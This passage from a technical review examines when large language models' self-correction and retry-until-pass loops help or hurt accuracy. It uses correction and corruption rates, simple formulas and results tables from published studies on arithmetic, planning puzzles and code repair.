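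|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 |

Mistral's final accuracy is close to what Llama scored alone, so Mistral may mostly have copied Llama. Llama fixed 40% of its wrong answers but broke 27% of its right ones. Because it started with five times as many right answers as wrong ones, its accuracy fell by 16.4 points. The net change depends heavily on starting accuracy, and a model with the same two rates that started at Mistral's 34.6% would gain 16.4 points.

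Extra material can raise the corruption rate even when the task stays the same. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks, and 357 programs passed the tests that define success. Reitich then had Llama revise those 357. It broke 28 when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. Eighty-three programs failed only with the extra material and 11 failed only without it, so the difference is clearly more than noise.

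The comparison excluded programs that failed at first, so it doesn't show how many of them revision would fix. By the break-even rule, revising all 960 programs with Mistral's material would be worthwhile only if it repaired more than 100 of the 603 that had failed. That is a correction rate of about 17%, which is possible.

### Repeated revision

If the two rates stay the same in every round, the formula also predicts where repeated revision leads. Accuracy stops changing when the number of answers fixed equals the number broken. Setting (1 − p)c equal to pγ and solving for p gives

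p = c / (c + γ)

If each round of review corrects 20% of the wrong answers and breaks 5% of the right ones, accuracy approaches 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance, because it multiplies that distance by 1 − 0.2 − 0.05, or 0.75.

| Starting accuracy | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 82.4% | 80% |
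| 60% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 75.3% | 80% |

Both models review equally well, but the one that starts at 90% gets worse and the one that starts at 60% improves. A review helps exactly when accuracy is below the long-run level, which is another way to state the break-even condition. An oracle check keeps the model from changing correct answers, so γ is zero and the predicted limit is 100%, however rarely the model fixes a mistake.

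Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had derived the same limit a year earlier in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds with eight models and eight datasets. Their prompt asked the question again, and the model saw only its latest answer. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted accuracy curves closely matched the measured ones. For Llama 3 8B, both rates were nearly constant from round to round. They also gave that model sets of starting answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and accuracy ended up at the same level each time. They call this level an upper bound, which is true only for a model that starts below it.

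Huang and colleagues used too few problems to test the prediction well. GPT-4 had a net loss of eight correct answers in the first round and five in the second. Constant rates would produce those losses if the fix rate c were about 32% and the break rate γ about 6%. That would mean roughly three answers fixed and 11 broken in the first round, and a long-run accuracy of 85%. But if the second-round loss had been seven answers instead of five, the estimate of c would drop to 8%. GPT-4-Turbo lost seven answers and then regained four, which no pair of constant rates can reproduce, though with 200 problems that pattern could easily be noise.

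### Do the rates stay fixed?

A stronger objection is that some mistakes are harder to fix than others. If a review quickly fixes the easy ones, only the hard ones remain, and the correction rate falls. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Yin Li (2026) tested three models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and gave them up to three rounds to correct their wrong answers. DeepSeek's chat model fixed six of its 30 mistakes in the first round and made no further progress. At a constant rate of 20% per round, it would have fixed about half of them by the third round. GPT-3.5 kept improving through the third round and fixed 68% of its 168 mistakes.

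Li's main finding, which he calls the accuracy-correction paradox, is that the most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its mistakes in a single attempt without hints. DeepSeek, at 94% accuracy, fixed 17%, while GPT-3.5, at 66%, fixed 27%, and Claude 3 Haiku, at 70%, fixed 29%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more calculation slips. This is plausible, but DeepSeek fixed five of 30 mistakes, and the confidence interval for its rate, 6% to 35%, includes the other two models' rates. Another limitation is that the models classified their own errors.

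Li sent only wrong answers back for revision, so the experiment has no corruption rate and can't show whether a review would help overall. Under the break-even rule, DeepSeek would lose accuracy if it broke more than five of its 470 right answers, or about 1%. GPT-3.5 could break up to 45 of its 332, or almost 14%, without losing accuracy. This difference is much larger than the difference in correction rates, and it comes mostly from the models' initial accuracy.

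The experiment also shows that finding and fixing mistakes are partly separate abilities. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect, but fixed 29% when asked to verify and correct them, probably because it solved the problems again. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect and fixed 27%. Li didn't measure how often the models called right solutions incorrect, so the 82% could come from accurate checking or from a tendency to call solutions incorrect whether or not they are.

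*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) measured both rates for more recent models, using the same two-rate model and reaching the same break-even condition. The datasets were GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps to answer. With repeated revision, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. These results cover eight models, although the abstract gives the number as seven. The models that did not lose accuracy all had corruption rates below 0.5%.

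That boundary fits the formula but is not a general rule. A model that fixes 20% of its mistakes can have a corruption rate of up to about 1% without losing accuracy if it starts at 95% accuracy, and up to about 13% if it starts at 60%. A limit near zero is to be expected for strong models on familiar benchmarks, because they have few mistakes left to fix.

Liu and Meng also deliberately lowered the corruption rate by prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first. The rate fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. A single round at 2% can't lower accuracy by more than two points, so the loss must have built up over several rounds. Another version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, defines the rates separately for each round. The prompt experiment is better evidence than a comparison between models because only the prompt changed.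 It also shows the limits of prompting, since the model stopped breaking correct answers but still gained almost nothing from self-correction.

### Better questions and training

One reply to Huang and colleagues is that they asked the model the wrong question. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Minimal Effort* (2024) describes a check called ProCo, which hides a number or name in the original problem, adds the model's answer and has the model recover what is missing. For the yogurt problem, ProCo might give the model Terry's $75 total and have it work out how many days he eats yogurt. If the model answers 30, the $75 answer passes. This gives the model a new problem with a known solution, which is more informative than asking for its opinion of its own work. With GPT-3.5, the method raised exact-match scores on open-domain questions by 6.8 points on average.

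The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) mostly agreed with Huang and colleagues. It found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction. It also found that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, and that large-scale training can make it work without such feedback.

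An early example of such training is SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), SCoRe produced clearly positive intrinsic self-correction. *S2r* (2025) first trains a model on curated examples of checking and correcting, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards for both the outcome and the intermediate steps. DeepSeek rewarded its reasoning model R1 for right answers without specifically rewarding self-correction, and the model learned to spend more time re-evaluating its first approach.

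These methods use reference answers during training, but the finished model doesn't need them, so Huang and colleagues' objection to oracle stopping does not apply. They also change what a first answer is, because a reasoning model may already have checked its work before it answers, which leaves less for a later review to find.

### Results across methods and newer models

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 self-correction methods on everyday reasoning, mathematics and programming, with about 100 questions from each dataset. They report large average gains on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. On GSM8K, Self-Refine added 5.3 points, but asking the model only to reason step by step, without any correction, added 5.5 points. This suggests that much of the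 benefit on arithmetic came from more reasoning. The same explanation does not fit GPQA, because step-by-step prompting slightly lowered accuracy there.

The choice of method mattered as much as the task. On GSM8K, RCI gained half a point, while a version of Reflexion lost 19 points without outside tools and gained three with them. DeepSeek-V3, which already had some reasoning training, stayed close to its baseline on most datasets. CorrectBench reports only accuracy before and after correction, so its results don't show whether a method that gained little left most answers alone or broke about as many as it fixed.

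*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports how often five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, fixed wrong answers and broke right ones. Both figures are shares of all questions. Dividing the first by the share of answers that were initially wrong gives the rate of wrong answers fixed, and dividing the second by the share that were initially right gives the rate of right answers broken.

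| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended reasoning | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

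In the logic problems, the model must assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. This task suits self-review unusually well because such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Neither model in the table changed a right answer to a wrong one.

In the last row, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose even though it abandoned 77% of its right answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because 89% of its initial answers were wrong. Many of the right ones were probably lucky guesses, and the review amounted to guessing again. At these rates, accuracy would level off at about 14% with repeated revision. Neither gain on this exam was statistically significant.

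Newer models can also have difficulty recognising a right answer. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each. At least one answer was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one for only 41.9%.

The strongest current models may do better, at least when revising programs. *Law And Order* (2026) compares multi-round methods for repairing programs that encode tax law. Repeated self-debugging worked well with GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-5.5's accuracy fluctuated and sometimes dropped sharply.

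### Deciding which answers to revise

A review that lowers accuracy on average may still make some useful corrections. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and on questions about cause and correlation (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. Three of the GSM8K results show that the corruption rate is not very informative on its own.

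| Model | Right at first | Fixed | Broken | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 230 of 1,319 | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,049 of 1,319 | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1,220 of 1,319 | 27 | 31 | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 points |

The model with the lowest corruption rate is the only one that lost accuracy. Llama's large gain is somewhat suspect because it started at 17%, while the plain baseline in CorrectBench averaged 86% on GSM8K across a group that included the same model. Zhang's first prompt or length limit may have lowered Llama's initial score, in which case the revision partly made up for a poor first attempt, as in the Self-Refine task. Phi's result is also harder to interpret because about half of its first solutions reached a length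 limit before the model had finished reasoning.

Zhang compared three policies: keep every first answer, accept every revision, or use a gate. The gate is a small statistical model that predicts whether a revision would help, based on the first answer and the language model's confidence in it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% after revising them all, and 86.0% with the gate. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate blocked the entire gain. Zhang also chose one of the three policies for each of 82 combinations, and in ten of them the chosen policy scored below the first answers. The records don't establish that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't learned from, so the gate's successes may be somewhat overstated.

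A gate needs labelled questions for training but not the reference answer to each new question, so developers can use it in practice. Reitich tested a simpler rule that estimates c and γ on one set of problems and skips the revision if the formula predicts a loss. When Llama 3.2 was given Mistral's solutions, the formula predicted a loss at every level of difficulty, so all the first answers were kept. This avoided a drop in accuracy from 85% to 65% on new problems. These estimates are less accurate when the mix of easy and hard problems changes. Estimating the rates separately for each level of difficulty cut the average prediction error roughly in half.

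A more selective check can also produce little gain. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), the researchers trained small classifiers to detect when a model was making an arithmetic error and asked the model to redo only the steps they flagged. Of 200 flagged steps, 178 were wrong. The best prompt fixed 11.8% of those, or about 21, and most prompts kept all 22 correct steps correct. The gain was small because the model could seldom fix a mistake, even when told where it was.

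When a model chooses between an original answer and alternatives, the order they are listed in can affect the result. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 pick one of four answers that Llama 3.2 had given to each of 200 GSM8K problems. With the original answer listed first, Qwen picked it 79% of the time. When Reitich shuffled the order, that fell to 28%. The corruption rate rose from about 2% to 8%, and the correction rate from about 26% to 35%. Five fewer final answers were correct, which could be chance. The low corruption rate in the original order came partly from Qwen's tendency to pick the first answer listed.

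### Which answer to score

The measured effect of a review also depends on which answer the researcher scores. In some of Zhang's runs on GSM8K, the model had to reply KEEP and repeat its previous answer, or CHANGE and give a corrected one. The researcher can score the applied answer, which the pipeline returns after following that decision, or the candidate, which is the number in the second reply whether or not the pipeline uses it.

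| Model | First answer | Applied answer | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 47.5% | 48.6% | 26.8% |

Scoring Qwen's candidate answers would suggest that the review had broken every correct answer, but the applied answers hardly changed. Zhang counted 664 failed changes for this model and warns that the gap reflects the format of the replies and how the software read them, so it is not evidence of bad arithmetic. The applied answer is the one to score when judging a pipeline, because the user receives it.

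Stable accuracy after a review does not mean that the model checked its answers well. OLMo 3 7B got 533 of 1,319 problems right both before and after its review, and the review fixed and broke no answers. The pipeline kept 1,301 answers, so if KEEP counts as a pass, the internal pass rate was 98.6% and accuracy was 40.4%. It kept 432 of those answers by default, without an explicit decision from the model. Counting only the 869 explicit KEEPs, the pass rate was still 66%.

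## Plans and puzzles: retrying until the check passes

In the arithmetic experiment, GPT-4 reviewed each answer once or twice. Many pipelines instead keep asking for new attempts until one passes a check. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds on puzzles and planning problems. They ran the loop with GPT-4 as its own critic, then with a program that checks answers perfectly. Self-criticism lowered accuracy on three of the four problem sets, and the perfect checker raised it on all four.

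### GPT-4 as its own critic

Each set had 100 problems. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player uses a limited number of colours to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the player lists moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with misleading names, such as an action called "succumb".

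In the self-critical loop, GPT-4 proposes an answer and then, in a separate prompt, judges whether it is correct. If it judges the answer wrong, the next prompt includes every earlier answer and criticism. In the comparison, a program checks the answer by doing the arithmetic, comparing the colours at both ends of each connection, or running the plan move by move. These checks are sound and also accept every right answer. They need only the rules of the puzzle, not an answer key, so developers could use them in a deployed system.

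The table gives the share of problems solved. In a bare retry, GPT-4 gets the original prompt again, with no mention of earlier attempts.

| Problem set | Single answer | Self-criticism | Sound check, told only "wrong" | Sound check, told the first error | Sound check, 15 bare attempts | Sound check, 25 bare attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
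| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

With 100 problems per set, the losses on the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld could be chance, but the loss on graph colouring is too large to be chance. Stechly and colleagues measured the critic separately, on 4,100 proposed answers for the Game of 24 and 500 for each of the other sets.

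| Problem set | Wrong answers accepted (false passes) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10%) | 213 of 1,029 (21%) |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (7%) | 113 of 118 (96%) |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |

The critic accepted only 30 of the 500 colourings, and 25 of those were wrong. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72% of the time, which sounds respectable, but a critic that rejected everything would have scored 76%. The accuracy of a check's verdicts is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. (The Blocksworld counts imply that 82% of verdicts were right, whereas the paper gives 72%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.)

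GPT-4's written criticisms were also unreliable. On graph colouring, they often cited connections that did not exist. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equals 24 but still marked it wrong.

### Retrying without feedback

On graph colouring, retrying with feedback worked about as well for GPT-4 as retrying without it, and the level of detail in the feedback made almost no difference. GPT-4 solved 37% of the problems when the program named the first error, 38% when the program reported only that the answer was wrong, and 40% with 15 attempts and no feedback.

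Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound check. That fits three of the problem sets but not Blocksworld, where telling the model its first invalid move raised accuracy to 87%, compared with 68% for retries without feedback. Retrying without feedback has the practical advantage that the prompt never grows. Outside Blocksworld, 25 such retries solved more problems than any version with feedback did in 15 rounds.

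However, the check was essential. When the researchers dropped it and took the most common of 15 answers, accuracy on every set stayed within two points of the accuracy of a single answer.

### What retrying does to the two measures

A short calculation shows how retries affect the pass rate and accuracy. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability a, independently of the others. The check accepts a right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. A single attempt then passes with probability

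q = as + (1 − a)f

A pipeline that allows R attempts fails to produce a passing output only if the check rejects all R of them, so

pass rate = 1 − (1 − q)^R

This approaches 100% as R grows, however poor the check is, provided that it sometimes accepts something. The share of passing outputs that are right is

as / q

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. An output that passes on the fourth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first, so extra attempts increase the number of passing outputs but not their reliability.

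Overall accuracy also depends on what the pipeline does when no attempt passes. If it returns the last attempt, accuracy starts at a and moves towards as/q, with each extra attempt closing a fraction q of the remaining gap. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same algebra but counts an unanswered question as a failure, so its success rate is the pass rate multiplied by as/q.

For example, suppose half of all attempts are right (a = 0.5), and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table compares this check with a useless one that accepts 65% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones.

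| Attempts allowed | Pass rate, either check | Accuracy, useful check | Accuracy, useless check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 66.9% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 68.4% | 50.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 69.2% | 50.0% |

Both checks accept 65% of attempts, so their pass rates are identical. A developer who saw only the pass rate rise from 65% to 98.5% could not tell whether accuracy had risen by 18 points or not at all.

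The most that retrying can add to accuracy is

as/q − a = a(1 − a)(s − f) / q

This is zero when s equals f, and negative when the check accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. It is also small when the model is almost always right. With a sound check, f is zero and every passing output is right, so only the number of attempts limits accuracy.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this quantity "verifier gain" and test whether it predicts real improvements. They paired each of 12 answering models with each of the same 12 as the checker. The answering model made up to ten attempts, stopping when the checker accepted one. If none passed, they kept the last attempt. Predicted and measured gains were correlated, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore use one round of labelled answers to estimate the benefit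 of a full loop before running it.

### Where independence fails

Given the critic's measured error rates on graph colouring, the formula predicts that 15 rounds would lower GPT-4's accuracy from 16% to about 13%. It actually fell to 2%, so the critic's wrong verdicts alone can't explain the loss. The later attempts must also have been worse than the first, probably because each new prompt contained more mistaken criticism.

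Bare retries avoid that problem because every attempt starts from the same prompt, but they also fall far short of the formula. With a sound check, 15 independent attempts with a 16% chance of success each should solve 93% of the graphs, and 15 with a 40% chance each should solve nearly every Blocksworld problem. GPT-4 solved 40% of the graphs and 68% of the Blocksworld problems. The 16% is an average, and the chance can vary from graph to graph. GPT-4 could colour some graphs easily and others almost never, and further attempts help little with either kind.

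Attempts can also be too similar. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, models told their answer was wrong still gave the same answer on consecutive attempts 47% of the time. Repeating a wrong answer wastes an attempt if the check is a program, but gives that answer another chance to pass if the check is a language model whose verdicts vary.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated checks of the same answer are not independent. A judge that has missed an error once is more likely than average to miss it again. A majority vote over several verdicts improves reliability only if it raises the acceptance rate of right answers relative to that of wrong ones.

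### Hard questions and imperfect tests

Differences in difficulty matter even more when the check is imperfect. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using programs written for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that come with a few tests each. They used the original tests as the check and much larger sets of extra tests as the ground truth. For most models, they collected 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

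In one task, a function must return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also rounded decimals down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but it failed the extra tests. People wrote the original tests, and the researchers assumed they would never fail a correct program. Tests written by a model can also be wrong about what a correct program should do.

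Weaker models had more false passes, even though the tests were the same for every model. For some of them, the share of passing programs that were right was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Retrying can't raise accuracy above that share, so those models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many attempts they had. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

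The share of false passes also rose with the number of attempts. Easy tasks tend to pass within the first few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. This rise is consistent with the formula, which still holds for any one task.

Stroebl and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate this for Llama 3.1 8B. About 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that each attempt produces a correct program, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones. Applying the retry formula to each group gives the following results.

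| Attempts allowed | Pass rate | Accuracy | Right among programs passing on the latest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 55.9% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 67.2% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 68.8% | 38.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 71.6% | about 37% |

If all the tasks were equally hard, with the same average accuracy, unlimited retries would raise accuracy to 83.5%. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, accuracy ends up about 12 points lower. This difference also makes a pilot test misleading, because a developer who examined only programs that passed the first time would find 83.5% of them right and might expect the same of programs that passed after retries.

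From the third attempt on, most newly passing programs are wrong. Whether to continue depends on how much worse a wrong program is than no program. In this example, the best limit is two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, and one attempt if it does twice as much harm. In experiments with real programs, the researchers found that when a false pass did four times as much harm as a right program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined.

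The conclusion that retrying soon does harm therefore holds only if the pipeline can return nothing. In the table, accuracy never falls, because every rejected program was wrong and its replacement might be right. If a developer would otherwise return the rejected program, retrying can only help. False passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers found no obvious reason for the difference.

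The same effect can contaminate training data. Developers often sample many solutions and train a model on those that pass a check. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that the risk of a false pass on any one problem does not depend on how many solutions developers sample. But a large sample makes a very hard problem more likely to yield at least one passing solution, which may well be wrong.

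### A check that gets stricter as the loop continues

The retry formula also assumes that the check is equally good in every round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* found that it was not, using a method called Thought-ICS. The model writes its reasoning in separate steps. If it judges its answer wrong, it identifies the first faulty step, keeps the steps before it and writes a new continuation. The experiment covered eight open-weight models and six sets of questions in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning.

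The models accepted 89% of right answers when checking their first attempts, but only 75% over all rounds. They became better at catching errors, flagging 55% of wrong first answers and 76% of wrong answers over all rounds. The overall accuracy of their verdicts stayed between 70% and 87%, which doesn't show how many right answers they rejected in later rounds.

At least part of this change is probably due to selection. Right answers that the model accepts leave the loop at once, so the right answers that remain include ones it has already rejected and ones to questions it finds hard to judge. The acceptance rate for right answers would therefore fall even if the model's judgement of any particular answer never changed.

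Even so, the loop fixed 10.8% of wrong first answers and broke only 3.9% of right ones. About half of the first answers were right, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points. A check can therefore reject many right answers and still be useful, partly because a model that tries again often returns to the right answer. By the break-even rule for corrections and corruptions, however, the same rates would lower accuracy for a model that started above about 73%.

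The average gain also varied widely between models. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models gained 10.4 and 11.1 points, while the six Llama and Qwen models gained between 0.4 and 2.4. The GPT-OSS models judged their first answers much more accurately, catching 85% and 88% of the wrong ones while accepting about nine in ten of the right ones. When the researchers also passed the model's criticism on to the next attempt, the GPT-OSS gains roughly doubled, but the smallest Llama model lost 2.2 points.

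The GPT-OSS gains may be larger than a user would see. The researchers had these models write their first answers without their usual hidden reasoning, so that all the steps would be visible. In a separate comparison, the larger model started at only 28% on competition mathematics, and Self-Refine raised it to 78%. Some of that improvement probably came from reasoning that the model would normally have done before its first answer.

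### When checking pays

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions, and found that the models gained least from checking their own answers. More accurate models were better judges overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a closely related model had written. A model from a different family was usually a better checker, and the less its own solutions resembled those of the model it checked, the fewer wrong answers it accepted.

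Reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking, probably because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Phrase counts are a rough measure of checking, but they are consistent with the pattern of gains across models.

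Checking helped most with Sudoku, logic formulas and mathematics. It helped less with factual questions, because a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't recognise it either.

Even when answers are easy to check in principle, a particular model may have trouble checking them. A few lines of code can check a graph colouring, yet GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct colourings. The model has to carry out the check rather than just output a verdict, and whether it does can depend on the prompt.

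### Better critics and better planners

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from self-criticism on the same kind of planning problem. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-criticism raised accuracy on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority of five verdicts on each plan raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached with a sound check. On Mystery Blocksworld, the model reached 37.8% with self-criticism and voting and 37.3% with the sound check, so its difficulty there was in writing plans rather than judging them.

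Their set-up differed from the GPT-4 experiment in several ways, including the model and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed only the critic's instructions. The full instructions included the rules of Blocksworld and told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, looking up each action's conditions, checking that they held and writing down the resulting state. The researchers then removed parts of these instructions and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

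| Critic's instructions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three-part procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Only a request to evaluate the plan carefully, step by step | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |

With the vaguest instructions, self-criticism added almost nothing, which is close to what earlier researchers had found. Each round takes one call to write a plan and one to criticise it, so the number of calls implies about 1.7 rounds per problem with the vague critic and three with the thorough one. The vague critic approved plans sooner, and most of the extra approvals must have been mistaken, which probably explains the small gain. Judging the pipeline by how quickly its plans passed would therefore have favoured the worst critic.

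False passes were still the most common error with the better instructions, and false alarms were rare. The method also raised accuracy from 68.0% to 89.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 42.8% to 64.2% with GPT-4o. It helped less on a harder set of problems about moving through rooms with locked doors, where accuracy rose from 39.7% to 43.5%, while a sound check brought it to 52.3%.

Current models are much better planners to begin with. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a sound validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro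 still solved 231.

These models had no external critic or tools, so the results don't directly measure self-criticism, but how well a model does alone affects how much a retry loop can add. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared models working alone with the same models in a pipeline of several agents, on four problem sets that included Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems either way. GPT-5-mini rose from 77% to 92%, and GPT-5.4 also did far better in the pipeline, solving every problem in three of the four sets.

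A sound validator is still the better check wherever one exists. Self-criticism is more useful for plans that no validator covers, such as a holiday itinerary described in plain English. But without a validator, the developer can't count the false passes automatically and needs people to judge a sample of the plans.

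## Short programs checked by tests the model wrote

Stroebl and colleagues checked programs against tests written by people, and assumed that a correct program would never fail them. New tasks often have no such tests, so many pipelines have the model write its own from the task description, and these can be wrong. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of test using four models from 2024. Accuracy rose when the models repaired programs using correct tests, but usually fell when they used tests they had written themselves.

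### True tests and self-written tests

In the experiment, each model wrote a program and ten tests from the same description. If the program passed all ten tests, the loop stopped. Otherwise the model had up to two rounds to repair it. In some runs the model received only a message that the program was wrong, while in others it received a failed test's input, the expected output and what the program returned.

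Chen and colleagues scored the programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to HumanEval and MBPP, and on 450 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the share of programs that were correct after two rounds. The last column is for a variant without test results, described later.

| Task set and model | First program | True tests, details | Own tests, "wrong" only | Own tests, details | Execution traces |
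|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval+** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |
| **MBPP+** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0% | 86.0% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
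| Llama 3 70B | 71.2% | 78.6% | 68.3% | 63.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.6% | 74.3% | 69.8% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | not run | 49.1% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8% | not run | 55.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.2% | not run | 27.8% | 27.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 35.8% | not run | 34.7% | 32.0% | 36.4% |

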